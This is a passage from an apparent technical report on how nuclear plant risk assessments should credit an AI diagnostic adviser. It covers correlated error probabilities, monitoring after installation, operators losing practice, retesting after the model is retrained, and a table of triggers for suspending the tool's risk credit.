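The NRC expects analysts to consider only reasonable alternative assumptions, meaning those that experts broadly accept and that have at least as sound a basis as the original. This standard helps little with AI advice, because experts have not broadly accepted any values for q or r. An analyst should therefore be slow to dismiss a pessimistic value just because few experts support it.

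If the same tool advises on several actions in one accident, the analyst must also use the same uncertain reliability for all of them. Suppose again that there is an 80% chance the advice is right 99.9% of the time and a 20% chance it is right 95% of the time. The average chance of wrong advice is 0.0108, and squaring this gives about 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ for two wrong messages in a row. But the tool has the same reliability both times, so the correct probability is 0.8 × 0.001² + 0.2 × 0.05², or about 5.0 × 10⁻⁴. Squaring the average gives a result that is too low by a factor of about four, even before allowing for a shared cause such as a bad sensor.

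### Monitoring after installation

If the action is needed only once in 10,000 years, plant staff will almost certainly never observe whether the tool improves it. Where real performance is hard to observe, the NRC recommends using the closest available evidence, including results from training scenarios. Staff could compare the tool's output with the instruments during ordinary shutdowns, record how often the detector flags an input, and test crews on the simulator with and without the tool.

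The table suggests that testing crews without the tool deserves at least as much attention as testing how they respond to wrong advice. At 99.9% reliability, accepting all wrong advice adds only 0.03 × 10⁻⁶ to the pessimistic value, while lost practice adds 0.25 × 10⁻⁶. The effect of lost practice is also hard to detect. If the share of difficult faults that crews misdiagnose without the tool rose from 30% to 45%, researchers would need about 160 runs before the change and 160 after it for an 80% chance of confirming the difference. To get that many runs, several plants would have to pool their training records.

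The NRC expects licensees to phase in a change more slowly when its effects are more uncertain. In *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) similarly suggests that extra protective measures may be appropriate during commissioning and early operation. The paper draws on discussions of two uses of machine learning to analyze images and is not a formal regulatory position. For an AI adviser, one such measure would be requiring a second operator to diagnose the accident without seeing the AI's advice. A plant that included this check in its PRA would have to update the PRA when it stopped doing the check.

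### Updates and withdrawal of credit

ONR warns that planned updates and unplanned shifts in the data can both invalidate earlier evidence about an AI system. It recommends assessing what each change could affect, and does not think every change requires complete retesting. Correcting a spelling mistake in a menu should not require new accident simulations. But moving the list of alternative diagnoses to another screen could change q and r even if the model stays the same, so the plant might need another crew study.

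After the model is retrained, its advice needs to be tested again. A claim of 99.9% reliability would again need about 3,000 error-free runs. At 25 minutes each, they would take 52 days on a real-time simulator. A vendor that wanted to update the model every month would need a faster simulator, or the plant would have to skip most updates.

US nuclear plant owners can make some changes without prior NRC approval under 10 CFR 50.59. In June 2026, the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.261, which endorses a risk-informed alternative to that rule's criteria (Federal Register, 2026). Under either process, a software update that looks minor could change the AI tool's reliability, on which its risk credit depends. The owner should therefore specify in the original application which updates suspend the credit, rather than decide each time. The table lists possible triggers.

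| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| The vendor retrains the model or changes the detector's threshold | Suspend the credit until new tests support the claimed reliability |
| The plant replaces steam generators or sensors, or raises its power | Suspend the credit until tests cover the new conditions |
| The tool gives wrong advice, or none, in a real event | Suspend the credit until engineers find the cause and recalculate f |
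| The detector flags more inputs during ordinary operation | Check for sensor drift and changes in the plant |
| Crews do worse without the tool | Raise b in the PRA and restore practice |
| The display changes | Repeat the crew study if q or r could change |

Suspending the credit does not return the plant to its original risk. If the tool stays on, the PRA should still include the errors it might cause. If the plant switches the tool off after operators have lost practice and b has risen to 0.015, the contribution is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, 50% higher than before installation. An owner who used the credit to justify longer pump repairs would also have to return to the shorter repair time limit until the credit was restored.
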